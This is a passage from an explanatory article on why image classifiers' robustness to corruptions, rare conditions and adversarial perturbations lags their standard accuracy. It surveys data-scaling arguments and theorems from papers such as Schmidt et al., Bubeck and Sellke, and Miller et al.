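The same reversal occurred with real images. The team fine-tuned more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world helped predict the label, and added label noise with a probability of 0.5. Among networks that fitted all the noisy labels, those with higher standard accuracy did worse under the shift. The regional shortcut alone was not enough to reverse the relation, which was positive when the labels were clean. It was also positive, but weaker, when networks did not fully fit the noisy labels.

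This mechanism is probably not the main one on the ImageNet tests, which the study did not include. ImageNet has wrong labels too. Two relabelings agree that about 6% of the validation set is mislabeled, and the training labels come from the same procedure. Yet for networks trained on those labels, accuracy on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet still follows a rising line when plotted against ImageNet accuracy.

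### Rare conditions

If a condition appears in one image in a million, ImageNet's 1.28 million training images contain about one example of it on average, and there is a 28% chance that they contain none. Finding 100 examples takes about 100 million images. If a class makes up a thousandth of all images, 100,000 images contain about 100 pictures of it. Finding 100 pictures of that class in the rare condition takes about 100 billion images, assuming the class is equally common in every condition. In general, requiring examples in a condition with frequency p multiplies the amount of data needed by 1/p.

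The figure of 100 billion applies only if a model has to see every class in the rare condition. A model that can learn about fog from foggy pictures of any class needs a thousandth as much data. Experiments with CLIP suggest that models transfer what they learn about drawings from one object to another.

When some conditions are rare, standard accuracy can also look nearly perfect while robustness is still poor. Suppose six unusual conditions appear in 1 in 10 images, 1 in 100, and so on down to 1 in a million, and no image has more than one of them. A model always fails in a condition until it has seen 100 examples of it, and then always succeeds. The standard test contains the conditions in their natural proportions, while the robustness test contains equal numbers of each.

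| Training images | Conditions learned | Standard accuracy (%) | Accuracy on the robustness test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 98.9 | 17 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 99.9 | 33 |
| 100,000 | 3 | 99.99 | 50 |
| 100 million | 6 | 100 | 100 |

Every tenfold increase in data adds one condition, or 17 points, to the robustness score. Real models improve more gradually, but in experiments with video, Orhan also found roughly equal gains from each tenfold increase.

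If the problem is that useful images are rare, selecting or making them should greatly reduce the amount of data needed. Drawings and other renditions are about 12 times as common in LAION's web images as in ImageNet, so a dataset with ImageNet's proportions would have to be about 12 times as large as one with LAION's to contain the same number of renditions. Augmentation can directly produce images that resemble some corrupted ones, which is consistent with the large gains on ImageNet-C that researchers achieved without new photographs.

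### Do models recognise common things better?

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured how a model's accuracy on a concept depends on how often the concept appears in its training data. They counted occurrences of 4,029 concepts, including ImageNet's class names, in five training sets of 3 million to 400 million image–text pairs. A pair counted only if the caption mentioned the concept and an image-tagging program also found it in the picture. For CLIP models, zero-shot accuracy on a concept rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of its frequency, so if one gain in accuracy took ten times as many examples, the next gain of the same size took about ten times as many again.

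The pattern remained when the team removed the 50 million training images most similar to the tests from a set of 200 million, and when they examined models trained only on artificial images. More than two thirds of the concepts were very rare relative to the size of the training sets. On a test the team built from 290 of the rarest, such as eggnog and the wormsnake, 40 CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet. The gap was smaller for the more powerful models, which gained about 1.6 points on the rare concepts for each point on ImageNet.

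This is good evidence that frequency matters, but rare concepts may also be harder for other reasons. A wormsnake, for example, looks much like other small snakes. The study also counted how often objects appear, not how often conditions do. A dog in fog is a common object in a rare condition, so the results support the rarity explanation for ImageNet-C only by analogy.

### A theorem about attacks

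In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that robustness to adversarial examples can require many more training examples than accuracy, whatever the learning method. In their model, an image is a list of d numbers. The two classes have typical images θ and −θ, where the entries of θ are about 1 in size. Each image is the typical image of its class plus random noise with standard deviation σ in each number.

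If σ is at most a small constant times d^(1/4), a single labelled example is enough for 99% accuracy. Now let an attacker change every number by up to ε. At the highest noise level the theorem allows, the number of examples n that any method needs for robustness satisfies

n ≥ c × ε²√d / log d

where c is a constant. Simply averaging the examples works with a number proportional to ε²√d, so the limit is nearly exact.

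A 224 × 224 pixel colour image has d = 150,528. The next table gives results at noise σ = d^(1/4), or 19.7, for a classifier that averages its training examples into a template and compares new images with it. This noise is slightly higher than the 99% guarantee covers.

| Training examples | Accuracy on unchanged images (%) | After random changes of 0.25 per number (%) | After worst-case changes of 0.25 per number (%) |
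|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 84 | 0.2 |
| 26 | over 99.9 | over 99.9 | 84 |

The classifier adds up weak evidence from all 150,528 numbers in the input. Random changes mostly cancel out, but an attacker can choose every change to weaken the evidence for the correct class. Reaching 84% accuracy under attack therefore takes 26 times as many examples as reaching it without an attack. That factor is large, but much smaller than the factors of thousands or millions discussed for web-scale data.

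Schmidt and colleagues found a similar gap in real photos of house numbers, where standard accuracy stopped rising at a much smaller training set size than accuracy under attack did.

### The gap can vanish, or grow enormously

The same paper describes a second model in which every number is either +1 or −1, like the pixels of a black-and-white picture. One example is again enough for high accuracy. If the classifier first rounds each number back to +1 or −1, it undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is also enough for robustness. Classifiers that only add up weighted numbers, without rounding, still need many more examples. In experiments, this rounding greatly reduced the data needed for handwritten digits, which are almost black and white, but made no clear difference on CIFAR-10's colour photographs.

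Where robustness does need more examples than accuracy, the extra ones don't need labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) proved this for the Gaussian model in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. Their method trains a classifier on a few labelled examples, uses it to label the rest, then trains the final classifier on those, which reduces the number of labels needed but not the number of examples. On CIFAR-10, they added 500,000 unlabelled images to the 50,000 labelled ones and reached 62.5% accuracy under the strongest attack they tested, compared with 55.4% for a leading method without the extra images. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) independently reached the same conclusion about labels.

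Irrelevant images make the method much less efficient. Carmon and colleagues calculate that if only a tenth of the unlabelled images are relevant, the classifier needs ten times as many relevant ones, and so 100 times as many images in total.

The gap can also be far larger than in the Gaussian model. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) constructs a task in which each example has d − 1 features that are +1 or −1, and the label depends arbitrarily on their combination. A last feature also reveals the label, but it is so small that an attacker can erase it. A classifier can be accurate by using only the last feature, but to be robust it has to learn the label of each of the 2^(d−1) combinations separately. With d = 31, there are about a billion combinations, and a training set the size of ImageNet would leave average accuracy under attack at no more than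 about 50.1%.

CIFAR-10 has something like the fragile last feature, although natural images are not arbitrary in this way. When Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which its images vary most, only about 2% of the variation remained. An ordinary network still reached about 85% accuracy using these faint patterns, which small attacks can easily overwhelm.

### Does robustness require larger models?

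Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a result about model size. A model's Lipschitz constant L is the most its output can change per unit of change in the input, so a small L protects against small attacks. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n training examples, each with d numbers, more closely than the noise in the labels should allow. Then, apart from factors that depend on the noise and the closeness of the fit,

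L ≥ √(nd/p)

Fitting n examples takes roughly n parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes roughly nd. If the number of parameters p stays fixed, quadrupling the number of examples doubles the lower limit on L. The law therefore implies that a model may have to grow with its data to fit that data smoothly, but it doesn't show that robustness needs more data.

Bubeck and Sellke estimate that robustness on the full ImageNet would take 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with 0.1 to 1 billion in networks trained to resist attacks at the time. They call this highly speculative, mainly because d, the dimension of the data, should reflect how many ways images vary rather than the number of pixels. One estimate they cite puts d at about 40, which would reduce the requirement to 560 million parameters, although they explain why the appropriate value could be higher.

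The law also assumes isoperimetry, which means roughly that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on most of the data. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) concludes that without this assumption, a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), other researchers have extended the law to the error measures commonly used to train classifiers.

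Prach and Lampert's experiments suggest that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was limited by data rather than model size. Networks built to have a small Lipschitz constant fitted the training images almost perfectly, even allowing for worst-case changes, but did much worse on test images. Doubling the training set added about 5 points of guaranteed robust accuracy, while more computation helped much less.

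### Why these results don't cover ImageNet-C or ImageNet-A

ImageNet-C uses corruptions, such as fog and blur, that were chosen without reference to any classifier. This made a large difference in the Gaussian example, where random changes left accuracy at 84% but worst-case changes of the same size reduced it to 0.2%. Many corruptions are also far larger than the changes an attacker may make, so resistance to small attacks doesn't guarantee resistance to fog. ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs selected because ResNet-50 misclassified them, whereas the theorems concern changes to an image.

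Schmidt and colleagues note that their lower limit also holds if the attacker shifts all images of a class by the same amount. This is a distribution shift, but the attacker has to choose its direction to cancel what the training examples revealed about θ. They leave open how much less data a milder shift requires.

### Why accuracies lie on a line

Miller and colleagues studied the milder case with almost the same Gaussian model. Under their shift, the typical image θ becomes αθ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and the noise changes from σ to γσ. For any classifier that adds up weighted numbers and was trained without knowledge of Δ, they proved that

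probit(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × probit(standard accuracy)

The approximation improves as d grows, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to the one the classifier uses. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a model with 84% standard accuracy gets 76% under the shift, and one with 97.7% gets 92%. Reaching 84% under the shift requires about 92% standard accuracy. Robustness needs more data here because the shift weakens the useful signal, and anything that improves standard accuracy also improves robustness.

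The theorem covers two classes and a simple kind of classifier, though nearest neighbours also followed the line in simulations. It doesn't fully explain the real lines, because in the theorem a classifier with 50% accuracy on the standard test also gets 50% under the shift, whereas ImageNet models with 50% standard accuracy score well below 50% on ImageNetV2.

The linear relationship between standard accuracy and accuracy on noisy pictures also depends on how the noise is structured. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to vary together, but ordinary Gaussian noise changes each pixel independently. When Miller and colleagues added this noise to CIFAR-10 pictures, standard accuracy explained only 44% of the variation in accuracy on the noisy pictures. It explained 93% when the noise was correlated across pixels in the same way as the pictures.

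A shortcut violates the assumption that the shift's direction is unrelated to the classifier. If a classifier relies on grass to recognize cows, moving the cows to a beach changes the feature it uses. Sanyal and colleagues varied the angle between the shift and the classifier in simulations with noisy labels. Standard and shifted accuracy moved in opposite directions when the shift directly opposed the classifier, but rose together again as the angle approached 90 degrees.

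Pretraining can violate the same assumption in a helpful way. If the pretraining images contain information about Δ, a model can learn to allow for the shift and score above the line, as CLIP did on drawings.
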